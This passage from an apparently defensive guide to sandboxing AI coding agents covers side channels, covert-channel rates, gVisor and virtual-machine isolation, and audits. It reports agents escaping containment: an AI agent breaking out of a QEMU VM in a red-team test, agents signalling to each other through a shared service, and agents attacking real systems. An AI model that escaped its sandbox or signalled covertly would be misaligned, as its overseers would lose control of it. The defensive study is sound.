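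Other attacks cross from one virtual machine to another. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes automated tests of processor isolation that took 88 machine-days. The tests showed that, on an AMD Zen 4 processor, one virtual machine could infer any recently used bit of another's memory.

AMD disclosed two related flaws, known as Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025 and at first said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable. It has since corrected that statement and added a third flaw, CVE-2026-0004. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported in November that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between virtual machines and the host, on its affected servers. A process inside a virtual machine could still infer data from that machine's kernel or from other processes on the same core.

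That remaining gap matters most to a team that runs an agent and its tests in one cloud machine. To close it, the team has to install a patched kernel and then stop and start the virtual machine, because a reboot from inside does not pick up the processor information the patch needs. As of 12 November, Debian had released a fix for the new flaw only in its unstable branch. Google rates the flaw as medium severity, and neither company reports any attacks.

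Two other attacks from 2026 work within a single Linux system, like the one in the running example. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that two MIT researchers got past Intel's and AMD's Spectre defences by using the few nanoseconds between the processor cleaning its predictor and using it. They read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. The second attack, Branch Target Reuse, is a form of Spectre variant 2 that targets compilers which translate code while a program runs. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, describes its use to leak the administrator's password hash. An attacker would still have to guess the password behind the hash,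 which is hard if the password is long and random.

Some similar-sounding processor flaws matter less for tool processes. *SKYFALL*, for example, lets privileged software read data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. This mainly threatens cloud customers who don't trust their provider. An ordinary tool process starts without the privileges the attack needs.

### Host-wide values in /proc

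The kernel also leaks information in ways that don't depend on the processor. A fresh /proc hides the host's other processes from the test run, but some of its files still give figures for the whole machine, such as free memory and load average.

Gao, Steenkamer and colleagues (2018) searched for these files systematically in *A Study on the Security Implications of Information Leakages in Container Clouds*. They read every file in /proc and in /sys, a similar directory for devices, once from a container and once from the host. If a file showed the same kernel data both times, no namespace isolated it. They found 21 such files and groups of files. Most of these leaks also existed on five commercial container services when last checked in November 2016.

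Few of these values are secret in themselves, but an attacker can use them to learn which containers share a machine, the first step in most attacks on a neighbour. One file holds a random identifier that the kernel creates at start-up, so two containers that read the same identifier run on the same kernel. If no such identifier is visible, two containers can record free memory every second for a minute and compare the results. *Co-residency attacks on containers are real* reports success rates above 90% for detecting neighbours on commercial clouds, including AWS and Azure.

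Kernel developers have closed some of these leaks. Linux 4.9 stopped showing containers the process IDs associated with other containers' file locks, and a patch for CVE-2017-5967 closed another leak that Gao and colleagues had reported. But each exposed kernel value needs its own fix, and some are hard to divide among containers. *Exploiting and Mitigating Information Leakage at the Container-Kernel Interface* (Dipta, Marin and colleagues, 2025) reports leaks that remained in hardened containers and were used to detect neighbours and identify their workloads.

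### The shared page cache

Copy Fail let a process change a file's data in the page cache, the kernel's shared copy, but a process can also learn from the cache without changing it. If a page of a program file is in memory, some program has probably used it recently. In *Eviction Notice*, Neela, Juffinger and colleagues report that reading such a page took 0.86 microseconds, compared with 46.66 microseconds for a page that had to come from disk. The difference is large enough to measure without special knowledge of the hardware.

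A program in one Docker container detected all five shells that researchers started in another container on the same machine. Outside containers, a program could identify which of about 100 popular websites a user had opened in Firefox, scoring 90.5% on a measure that combines missed and false detections. It could also record when a user pressed keys in a text editor. The timing does not directly reveal which keys were pressed, but it can help an attacker guess them. The keystroke attack required most of the machine's memory to be full, which a developer might notice.

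Linux kernel developers have restricted two system calls that revealed which pages were in memory. They restricted the first after *Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem. Linux 6.5 then added a new call that revealed the same information, and developers restricted that call in February 2025. Another call still reveals it, and so does timing an ordinary read.

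The attacker and victim must use the same file, as they can in the running example and in containers that share an image. Giving the sandbox its own copy of the system files would prevent this sharing.

### How fast a covert channel can be

Two processes can communicate through almost anything that one can change and the other can observe. In one channel that Gao and colleagues built, the sender locked a file to send a 1 and released it to send a 0, while the receiver watched the host-wide list of locks. In another, the sender varied how much memory it used and the receiver watched the free-memory figure.

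A channel can also rely on contention, where one process slows another by using the same resource. The receiver then only needs a way to detect that its own work has slowed down, not statistics from the kernel.

The results in the table come from Neela and colleagues, and from Gao and colleagues' own measurements and survey of earlier work. The times do not include error correction.

| Shared resource | Published rate in bits a second | Time for a 256-bit key | Condition or fix |
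|---|---|---|---|
| Page cache, direct query | 301,600 | 0.8 milliseconds | Linux restricted one query in 2025, but another still works |
| Page cache, timed reads | 34,400 | 7 milliseconds | Both processes can read the same file |
| List of file locks | 22,186 | 12 milliseconds | Linux 4.9 hid the process numbers but not the locks |
| Memory bus | 108 | 2.4 seconds | Reportedly works for about a fifth of containers that share a machine |
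| Processor temperature | 45 | 6 seconds | The processes run on nearby cores |
| Free memory | 13.6 | 19 seconds | Both processes see the host's memory figures |

Noise reduces the useful rate. If noise flips each bit independently and affects zeros and ones equally, the channel's capacity is

C = r(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here r is the number of raw bits sent per second, and p is the probability that a bit arrives flipped. H(p), the binary entropy, is the share of the raw rate lost to errors. C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which the receiver can recover the message reliably. When p is 0, H(p) is 0 and C equals r. When p is 0.5, H(p) is 1 and C is 0, because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

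Suppose the test run sends a 256-bit key over a fairly good channel, one that carries 1,000 raw bits a second with a 10% error rate. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 1,000 × 0.531, or 531 bits a second. At that rate, sending the key takes 256 / 531 seconds, or about half a second.

If a very poor channel carries one raw bit a second with 30% errors, H(0.3) is about 0.881. The capacity is 0.119 bits a second, so sending the key takes about 2,157 seconds, or 36 minutes. Both results are best cases for the attacker, because practical error correction achieves less than the channel's capacity, especially for short messages.

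The poor channel would still be fast enough for an afternoon-long coding session, but in a one-minute test run it could carry only about 7 bits. A defender who cannot close a channel can therefore still reduce the risk a lot by limiting how long untrusted code runs and how long credentials stay valid. An access token valid for ten minutes would expire before the poor channel had delivered 256 bits of it.

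### Evidence from AI agents

There is little public evidence that AI agents can use such channels. Human researchers built the Cloudflare, VMScape and page-cache attacks, so the results do not show how well a model would do alone.

Two observations suggest that agents may at least try to use side or covert channels. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a shared package service, which was in effect a covert channel, though it relied on stored data and not on timing. In a separate test of a virtual machine, an agent tried to exploit hardware flaws.

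AI systems have already written working kernel exploits, which, like timing attacks, require patient measurement and adjustment to one particular machine. The code for VMScape and *Eviction Notice* is public, so an agent would not have to invent the method. It would be unwise to build a sandbox on the assumption that agents cannot carry out timing attacks.

### What the defences achieve

**Processor mitigations** come first because they take little effort to apply and block known attacks. They come as updates to the kernel and the processor's firmware, and sometimes require fully stopping the virtual machine. Researchers keep finding ways around them, as the attacks of 2026 showed. Linux also lets administrators turn off groups of mitigations to gain speed. Kaplan's *Document new attack vector controls* added the settings for this to the kernel's documentation. An administrator should leave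 on the mitigations that protect programs from each other on any machine where an agent runs strangers' code.

**Keeping tenants off the same core** stops them from sharing the caches and predictors that belong to that core. An administrator can turn off the second thread on each core or assign whole cores to one tenant, but this reduces the work the machine can do. The kernel warns about VMScape when threads share a core without adequate protection. Separate cores don't stop page-cache leaks or Gao and colleagues' lock channel, which worked wherever on the machine the two containers ran.

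**Coarser clocks** slow an attack down, but Cloudflare's experience shows that an attacker with a network connection can use a remote clock instead. They are even less useful for a tool process, because compilers and test frameworks expect a normal clock. The covert channels through the page cache also don't need a precise shared clock.

**Hiding host statistics** closes the channels that depend on reading them. Gao and colleagues suggest blocking access to the files with AppArmor or making them unreadable, which needs no change to the kernel. Some programs will break or run slowly, such as a test runner that checks the processor count to decide how many tests to start. Contention remains a usable channel because the process can still measure its own speed.

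A similar restriction would help with the page cache. The fastest attacks begin with a request for the kernel to drop a file's cached pages, and Neela and colleagues propose requiring a privilege for that request. A sandbox builder can already block it with a seccomp filter, because the request is a plain number in a system call that the filter can read. Slower attacks that push pages out by filling the memory would still work.

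**Separate machines** remove the shared processor, memory and kernel. They cost more and take longer to start, but none of the other measures covers undiscovered processor flaws. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledges that no complete defence against Spectre is known for tenants who share hardware, whether the provider separates them by process, container or virtual machine. Two machines on one network can still exchange signals through a shared service, so the network rules remain necessary.

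**Keeping secrets off the host** protects them even when a side channel succeeds, because they aren't on the machine being attacked. In the running example, the tests would run on a machine that holds the repository and perhaps a short-lived token, while the developer's SSH keys, browser sessions and cloud credentials stay elsewhere. This is also the easiest of these defences to check, since an administrator can list the credentials on a machine, whereas some processor flaws are still undiscovered. The repository may still be confidential, and a covert channel could carry parts of it to another process on the same hardware.

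## gVisor and virtual machines

Giving every test run its own computer would end kernel sharing, but most teams can't afford it. gVisor and virtual machines each achieve part of that effect on one machine by putting a second kernel between the tool process and the host kernel. The tests in the running example then no longer send their system calls straight to the code that contained Copy Fail.

### How gVisor answers a system call

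gVisor does a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary program on the host. Its main part, the Sentry, is a rewrite of much of Linux in the programming language Go, with its own filesystems, memory management, network stack and process table. When a confined process makes a system call, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry answers it. The gVisor project gives two examples in its introduction for security researchers:

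- **A process asks for its own process number.** The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and replies without involving the host kernel.
- **A process waits for data from another process in the sandbox.** The Sentry may ask the host kernel to pause one of its threads. The host then does some of the work, but the Sentry chose the system call and its arguments.

The Sentry itself runs under a seccomp filter, in its own namespaces and with few capabilities. It cannot start programs on the host, and in some configurations it also cannot open files or create sockets there. A companion process, the Gofer, opens the permitted files and passes their handles to the Sentry.

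To take over the host, an attacker generally needs a flaw in the Sentry and another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry may call. The Sentry is written in Go, which also prevents most of the memory corruption that many kernel exploits rely on. Google Cloud reported that neither Fragnesia nor the packet-filter flaw CVE-2026-23111 affected clusters using GKE Sandbox, its service for running containers under gVisor. Google develops gVisor, but its claim is plausible because the Sentry handles networking in its own code and does not pass networking requests to the host's packet filter.

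This protection begins only when gVisor starts. In a bulletin about several flaws in containerd, a program that manages containers, Google Cloud notes that containerd processes some mount settings on the host before it calls gVisor. One of the flaws let an attacker add host folders and devices to a restored container.

### How a virtual machine answers the same call

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which receives the tests' system calls and manages its own files, processes and memory. Only certain events, called VM exits, pass control to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

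On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, inside the host kernel, controls the guest's use of the processor and memory. A host program such as QEMU emulates the guest's disks, network cards and displays. When the tests read a file that the guest has not cached, the guest kernel sends a request to the emulated disk, and QEMU reads the data from a file on the host.

Neither design is safer in every case. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that device code in the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the program that emulates a virtual machine's devices often runs without a sandbox of its own. The project is defending its own design, but the flaws found in 2026 support both points.

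### What each design does to the known escapes

| Kind of escape | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the host kernel | Narrows it to the few calls the Sentry makes | Narrows it to KVM and device code |
| Kernel code exposed by user namespaces | Removes the direct route, because inner capabilities apply only to the Sentry's resources | Moves it to the guest kernel, where an attacker may become guest root |
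| Surplus capabilities and start-up flaws | Narrows it, but container software still acts on the host first | Narrows it, but launch and copying tools still act on the host |
| Host folders shared too widely | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
| Gaps in filters and profiles | Narrows it, except for writable files that the host will use | Narrows it, with the same exception |
| Host programs that act on written files | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
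| Network exceptions and permitted services | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
| Leaks through kernel state | Narrows it, though file reads may still depend on the host's page cache | Narrows it, because the guest has its own kernel figures and page cache |
| Leaks through the processor | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |

Red Hat tested part of this pattern in July 2026 by placing the same coding agent in three containers on a cluster. One ran in a small virtual machine, one ran under NVIDIA's OpenShell, and one had both. OpenShell is a sandbox that combines Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. The tester then ran two attacks without asking a model to carry them out.

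In the first attack, a command sent the container's environment variables, which can include access keys, to a listening server. The virtual machine had no network policy, so the data got out, but OpenShell's proxy blocked the transfer. The second attack used Copy Fail to change a harmless marker file. Under OpenShell alone, the change also appeared in a fresh container started from the same image. In the virtual machine, the file did not change because the file-sharing method did not expose the host's page cache to the guest. Only the container that combined OpenShell with a virtual machine stopped both attacks.

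Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, and OpenShell lacked Docker's block on AF_ALG sockets. But blocking one socket family would not have protected against flaws elsewhere in the kernel, so the test still fairly illustrates the different purposes of a network proxy and a second kernel.

### What the guest and the host still share

To be useful to a developer, an agent in a virtual machine needs files, a network and a way to receive commands. Each of these requires code on the host that accepts data from the guest.

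stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 flaws in that product, published between June and mid-November 2026, none of them in the hypervisor itself. Five were in network rules or credential handling, and four were in code that shared, copied or unpacked files. The other three were in a socket relay, Git commands that ran on the host, and the way a background service started.

Many of these mistakes also affect ordinary sandboxes. The domain list did not cover DNS lookups, and the socket relay checked a path and then used it again. A block on another kind of network traffic disappeared when Docker's service restarted.

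INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker that let sandboxed code write to a host folder shared as read-only. Docker applied the restriction to the container inside the virtual machine but not to the file share beneath it, so the code could find the folder's other path and write to the host through that. The host's file server should have enforced the restriction, because code inside the virtual machine cannot change what happens there.

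The guest also runs on the host's processor, so attacks that exploit speculative execution, such as VMScape, remain possible, and gVisor offers no general protection against them.

### Januscape: a flaw in the hypervisor's part of the kernel

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) let a virtual machine crash its host or, potentially, take it over. The flaw had been in KVM since 2010 and affected both Intel and AMD processors. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid a $250,000 reward for it.

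The flaw involved nested virtualisation, which means running one virtual machine inside another. For this, KVM keeps extra tables that translate the inner machine's memory addresses. Before reusing a table page, KVM checked that it covered the right part of memory, but not that it served the same purpose. As a result, KVM could keep using memory it had already freed. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the fix adds the missing check in one line.

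According to *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), an attack mainly required the host to offer nested virtualisation to the guest and the attacker to control the guest's kernel, for example by loading a module into it. A guest's root user can normally load modules. The tests in the running example might gain control of the guest kernel through any unpatched flaw in it, and many agent virtual machines give the agent root from the start so that it can install software.

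The main kernel project released fixes on 4 July 2026, two days before the public disclosure, but distributions took longer. On 11 July Ubuntu still listed the fix as pending for every release. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos Linux was vulnerable. Cozystack says a working exploit came out with the disclosure. Arnold says the published code only crashes the host, and that some reports claim a full exploit exists.

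Until a fixed kernel was available, administrators could turn off nested virtualisation. This has almost no effect on a developer who runs one local virtual machine, and gVisor's default mode doesn't need virtualisation either. But a team that starts small virtual machines inside a rented cloud machine needs nesting, so it would lose its sandbox with this workaround.

### SharedRoot: a shared folder as wide as the disk

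In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could leave its local virtual machine on a Mac without any flaw in the hypervisor. The researchers named the attack SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials on a Mac* describes two parts:

1. The virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole filesystem, which only the guest's root user could reach.
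2. Cowork ran its commands as an ordinary guest user, but a Linux kernel flaw, pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), let that user become root.

The agent could then read and change anything the Mac's logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The researchers had connected one folder and sent one short message, and they saw no permission prompt. They estimated that about 500,000 macOS users who ran Cowork locally were exposed.

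Ordinary users in the guest could access only the chosen workspace and a configuration folder, but this limit did not apply to guest root. Anthropic described it as applying to the whole guest. Most of the Mac's files were therefore protected only by the separation of users in the guest, as on an ordinary Linux system. Anthropic lists that separation among the restrictions that the virtual machine itself applies, and a kernel flaw in the guest can defeat it.

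Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most people but leaves anyone who still runs it locally exposed. The main kernel project had fixed pedit COW in mid-June, so updating the guest kernel would close this route to root, but the next such flaw would reopen it. The researchers' main recommendation, reported in TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, is more durable. They suggest sharing only the folders the user has connected, which would keep the user's keys out of reach, or at least making the share read-only, which would still leave the keys readable.

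### An AI agent against an ordinary virtual machine

People looked for a way out in these two cases, but an AI agent did most of that work in a test that the security firm Trail of Bits published in August 2026. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape a QEMU virtual machine and read a file on the host. After each success, Dinaburg updated the host and let the agent try again.

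| Round | State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel not fully updated | Januscape | The host froze after about an hour |
| 2 | Latest kernel for Debian 12 | Two flaws in libslirp, which gives virtual machines a network connection | Escape |
| 3 | QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the latest source | Three previously unknown flaws, plus one already fixed in the main kernel | Escape |

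Dinaburg counts the first round as an escape because the agent had built its own exploit for Januscape and would probably have got it working. However, the round showed only that the guest could crash the host.

The second and third rounds show a weakness in relying on a distribution's updates. In the second round, Debian 12 still shipped a libslirp version with a known flaw, and the agent combined that flaw with a bug that the developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. In the third, Debian's kernel lacked a fix for a similar reason.

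The test used one developer's machine with an AMD Zen 3 processor, and Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's defences against processor attacks. Turning them off made the host less typical but probably didn't decide the outcome. The agent tried to read host memory through hardware flaws, found the method too unreliable, and went back to software bugs. It also attacked the host's print server, but AppArmor stopped it.

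The agent worked for about 12 hours with little help, apparently in the last round. Dinaburg mainly restarted the machine when it froze. The agent program ran on the host and connected into the virtual machine, so that a crash in the virtual machine would not end the session. This setup may have made it easier for the agent to identify the host's software. Trail of Bits also had early access to the model through a joint project with OpenAI. A test on one machine can't provide a success rate like those researchers have measured for containers, but it shows that a standard virtual machine does not always contain an agent.

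Dinaburg concludes that defenders can "no longer assume a mere VM will contain a sufficiently advanced AI agent" and should treat such an agent like a skilled, persistent attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees that a VM won't contain such an agent. In a comment there, a reader relays a reply from QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini, who said that one of the flawed features was needed only for Windows XP and 2003 and should be retired. Dinaburg had built QEMU with as few features as possible, but this one was still present.

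The agent did less well against Firecracker, a replacement for QEMU with a deliberately small attack surface. It did not escape, but it froze the host through further Linux kernel flaws, all of which the main Linux project had already fixed. Firecracker's smaller size did not prevent these crashes because it runs on the same host kernel. Dinaburg calls Firecracker a substantially harder target but thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. He also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment for each use. Both measures suit the running example, since a test run needs only minutes.

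### When two layers multiply protection

If one layer can fail, an obvious response is to add another. The chance that an attacker gets through both is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing during a project. If the failures are independent, the second layer still has a 10% chance of failing after the first has failed, so the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If every attack that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, the chance that both fail is 10%, the same risk as with no second layer.

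Most real cases lie between layers that fail independently and layers that always fail together. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of failing, which includes a 5% chance of an event that defeats both, such as a flaw in a kernel they share. When that event doesn't happen, each layer fails about 5.3% of the time. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. That is more than five times the 1% chance for fully independent layers.

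A seccomp filter and an AppArmor profile depend on the same kernel, so one memory error there can defeat both. gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, shares no code with the host kernel, so the two are closer to independent. A virtual machine with a Linux guest on a Linux host falls between these cases. The same bug may exist in both kernels, but an attacker inside the guest often cannot reach the host's copy.

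Configuration can also make both layers fail together. If a team shares the developer's home folder with the virtual machine and then with a gVisor container inside it, both layers expose the keys in that folder, even if neither has a flaw.

A single capable attacker can also cause both layers to fail. An agent that can find new flaws in QEMU is more likely than an average attacker to find one in the next layer, so multiplying failure rates measured against ordinary malware would underestimate the risk that both fail. Multiplying also applies only to attacks that both layers would normally stop. In Red Hat's test, only one layer was effective against each attack, so using both products covered more kinds of attack but did not make either product less likely to fail against the attacks it was meant to stop.

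### What the isolation costs

A virtual machine has to start a complete kernel, and the host has to reserve memory for it in advance. gVisor avoids that startup and can take and release memory as needed. Anthropic ranks the delay in its own products in the same order. Claude Code's built-in sandbox adds little, Anthropic's server-side code execution adds more because it has to start a gVisor container, and Cowork's local design adds the most because it has to start a full virtual machine.

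The total delay from start-up time depends on how often the team starts a new virtual machine. If a machine takes three seconds to start and an agent runs 400 commands in a session, a new machine for every command would add 20 minutes, while one machine for the whole session would add three seconds. But keeping the same machine for a long session gives malicious code more time and lets it set traps for later commands. A reasonable compromise is to start a new machine for each test run, which would add only one minute for 20 runs.

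How much a program slows down afterwards depends on the type of work. Under gVisor, a program that mostly calculates uses the processor directly and loses little speed. A package installation that opens thousands of small files makes far more system calls, and gVisor has to intercept each one. A virtual machine's guest kernel can answer repeated reads from its own cache, which is faster but may store the same data twice. gVisor also lacks some specialised Linux features, so a team should run its full test suite under gVisor before adopting it.

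Virtual machines can also be less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the agent couldn't run if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent program out and kept only code execution inside. It considers the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code. One advantage of the old design was that no part of the agent outside the boundary could grant an exception.

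Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor what the agent does. Many companies install endpoint monitoring software, which checks the programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. On a machine running Cowork locally, this software detects only a single hypervisor process and cannot inspect the guest. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. gVisor similarly hides its processes from the host's process list, though it has its own monitoring feature.

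A team can run a monitoring program inside the guest, but an attacker who becomes guest root may stop it or falsify its reports. Records from the network proxy and the host's file server are harder to tamper with from inside the guest, because the host writes them.

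## Inspecting a configuration

A defender can find many of the faults described so far without attacking anything. They can write down what the policy is supposed to enforce, read the limits the kernel has recorded for a running test, and compare the two.

### Claims that an observation can refute

The claim "The tests cannot reach the internet" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which processes count as tests or whether the proxy counts as the internet. A checkable claim names the process, the action, the object and the exceptions, as in "No process that the test command starts can send data to another machine, except through the proxy to packages.example.org." One packet to any other machine would refute it. The running example's four claims about reading, writing, running and communicating all need to be this specific.

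Some claims should cover what happens when the sandbox fails to start or loads the wrong settings. Anthropic's standalone runtime does not start if its settings file is empty or invalid, but if the file is missing, it starts with built-in limits. These limits block the network and nearly all writes, so the session would probably soon fail visibly, but any rules the user had written to hide folders would not apply. Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded.

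Vendor advice can supply further claims to check. NVIDIA recommends that users approve an action that would break isolation, such as a network connection, every time it occurs, and considers "allow-once / run-many" inadequate. An inspector can check this by looking for stored approvals in the agent's settings. NVIDIA also recommends managing sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them. An inspector can check that nothing from an earlier session remains when a new one starts.

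The claims also have to cover access that was granted on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a hacking test so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. Comparing the running process with its settings would not have revealed a problem, because the settings allowed internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how the institute designs its tests.

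### Reading the limits in force

Settings files and documentation are weak evidence of what confines a process. Plaskett found that controls can differ widely between the graphical and command-line versions of the same agent, and between operating systems. Cursor's graphical version turns its macOS sandbox on by default and generates the Seatbelt profile at run time from the user's settings, so a profile copied from one machine may not match the profile on another. In Claude Code, the `/sandbox` command displays the current mode, which is a useful first check, but it shows only what the agent program is set to apply to shell commands.

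On Linux, the kernel keeps a record of each process in a numbered folder under /proc. The inspector should start the tests through the agent in the usual way, then read the record of a test process while it runs. The agent program itself will have different limits from the test process, and a shell that the inspector opens by hand may too.

| Limit | Where Linux records it | How an inspector can misread it |
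|---|---|---|
| User identity | `status`, `uid_map` | User 0 inside the sandbox may be the developer's ordinary account on the host |
| Capabilities | `status` | A full set may apply only inside a user namespace, and an empty set may be replaceable with a full one in a new namespace |
| Namespaces | `ns` | Every process has an entry for each type, including types it shares with the host |
| Mounts | `mountinfo` | A correct entry may lie hidden under a later mount |
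| Seccomp filter | `status` | The value 2 means that a filter is loaded, whatever it permits |
| AppArmor or SELinux | `attr/current` | A profile can be attached in a mode that only logs violations |
| Open handles | `fd` | A handle can lead to a folder that is absent from the process's own file hierarchy |
| Environment variables | `environ` | A hidden credential file may have a copy here |

The inspector compares the test run's namespace identifiers with those of an ordinary host process. If both have the entry `ipc:[4026531839]`, the test run shares the host's namespace for inter-process communication. Someone who reads only one of the two entries could mistake it for proof of isolation.

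A list of open connections contains only those in use. To find other reachable sockets, the inspector has to search every folder visible in the sandbox for socket files and identify which host program listens on each.

The /proc record shows that a seccomp filter exists but not its rules. An administrator can extract the rules through a debugging interface on kernels that support it, or read them in the source code of the exact agent version. Landlock's rules have no entry in /proc. macOS has no comparable folder, so the inspector has to capture the profile as the agent passes it to sandbox-exec.

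For a virtual machine, the inspector needs to check both the guest and the host, because the guest's /proc describes only the limits that the guest kernel enforces. The host check covers the hypervisor process and the folders it shares with the guest. On Kubernetes clusters, a team selects gVisor with one line in a workload's configuration. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a guide to the payment card industry's container advice, suggests checking for that line on high-risk workloads. Because the line is only a request, the inspector should also confirm on the host that gVisor is running the workload.

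Finding a secure configuration on one laptop doesn't show that the rest of the team uses it. Anthropic publishes an example development container that a team can copy into its repositories, but calls this a convention because developers can still run Claude Code outside the container. To prevent that, an organisation has to control which software its developers can install.

### How much kernel code is within reach

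The simplest measure of attack surface is the number of system calls the filter permits. An inspector can trace a normal test run and treat any permitted call that the run didn't use as a candidate for removal.

The number of system calls a filter allows is a weak proxy for risk because calls differ greatly in how much code lies behind them. One call just returns a process number, while ioctl passes requests to whichever device driver the process has opened. The io_uring interface consists of three calls out of more than 450, yet most of a year's submissions to Google's exploit reward programme used it. Blocking those three would have lowered the count by less than 1%. Blocking fifty obscure calls with a few lines of code behind each would lower it far more but improve security far less. The count also doesn't show which arguments the filter allows. Docker's filter permitted the socket call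 for nearly every protocol family, including the one that Copy Fail needed.

The estimate should include the kernel modules already loaded and any others the sandbox can cause to load, since a process can make the kernel load a module by requesting an unusual protocol. An administrator can block individual modules or forbid all further loading after start-up. The second option is practical on a build server but awkward on a laptop, where new hardware may need a driver.

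Code coverage is a more relevant measure. Researchers run a workload on a kernel that records which of its lines execute, then count those lines. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compared Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker by their use of host kernel code. gVisor and Firecracker executed substantially more of it than ordinary Linux processes did. gVisor and containers executed largely the same code, though at different frequencies.

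That result shows that a second kernel does not necessarily reduce the amount of host code in use. It does not show that containers are safer, because it measures coverage only under a normal workload. Hostile code in a container can make any permitted call with any arguments, including many calls that no benchmark program makes. Under gVisor, the Sentry makes the calls to the host, so an attacker has much less control over the same lines of host code. The measurements are also six years old, and both products have changed since.

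MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, states the usual view that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor, which makes containers the weaker form of isolation. The inspector should list a virtual machine's emulated devices and remove those the tests don't need. A test run doesn't need a display, for example, and the passage that Schneier quotes from Dinaburg's escape test cites a display as a harmless-looking feature that added exploitable code.

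These measures are most useful for comparing two versions of the same configuration, where a newly reachable driver or protocol is easy to spot. None of them gives a probability of escape.

### Which fixes are running

The inspector needs the running version of the host kernel, any guest kernel, the container runtime, the agent, and the hypervisor with its device libraries. The installed version can differ from the running one, because a kernel or agent session keeps running its old code after an update until somebody restarts it. Some products also include their own copies of shared components. Codex has shipped its own bubblewrap, so an administrator who checked only the system's package would have examined the wrong file.

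A vulnerability scanner misses any fix without a CVE number, such as the one for the second flaw in Claude Code's proxy. For important layers, the inspector should review the changes between the running version and the original project's newest release. This used to be too much reading for most teams. Alsawaf's AI triage of kernel flaws cost about 40 cents per flaw, which suggests that a team could afford to triage fixes without a CVE number in a similar way. However, Alsawaf's triage started from flaws that already had one.

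If a distribution hasn't released a fix, the inspector should record how the machine is protected in the meantime, for example by a disabled module, and when to check again. Such entries go out of date quickly. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to prepare now for a wave of patches that will address decades of technical debt.

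### What the tests can write and who reads it

The mount list shows every place where the tests can write. Finding the host programs that later use those files is harder, and any program the inspector misses can run a planted command. People who list these programs from memory tend to name the editor and Git but forget the extension that looks for Python interpreters.

An administrator can have the host log which programs open files in the workspace during an ordinary working day, including when someone opens the project, commits a change or switches branches. The inspector then notes whether each program runs commands from the files it opens, loads them as code, follows paths in them, or only parses them. Search indexers and backup software usually only parse files, which is less dangerous, but a malformed file may still trigger a memory error in one of them.

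This map should include the agent's own tools, because some run outside the sandbox and are not restricted by its mounts. Plaskett recommends listing every tool a model can call and the arguments each one accepts, because any of those arguments may be a way in.

Protected files need checking one by one. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime searches subfolders for copies of sensitive files when it starts, but the search is shallow and Anthropic promises only its best effort. A project with deeply nested repositories may therefore have unprotected Git settings, even ones that existed before the session. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, which covers nested and newly created repositories too. Anthropic also tells users to install the runtime outside every writable path, because a confined session could otherwise alter the program that will confine the next one.

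### Benchmarks, audit tools and official advice

The best-known checklist for Docker comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit. *The CIS Security Standard for Docker available now* (McCune, 2016) announced an early edition for Docker 1.12. Free tools such as Docker Bench for Security and, for Kubernetes clusters, kube-bench automate many of the checks. These tools are good at finding privileged mode, shared host namespaces, a mounted Docker socket or a disabled filter, which are among the mistakes that AI models exploit most easily. A team that runs its agents in Docker should fix whatever the tools find.

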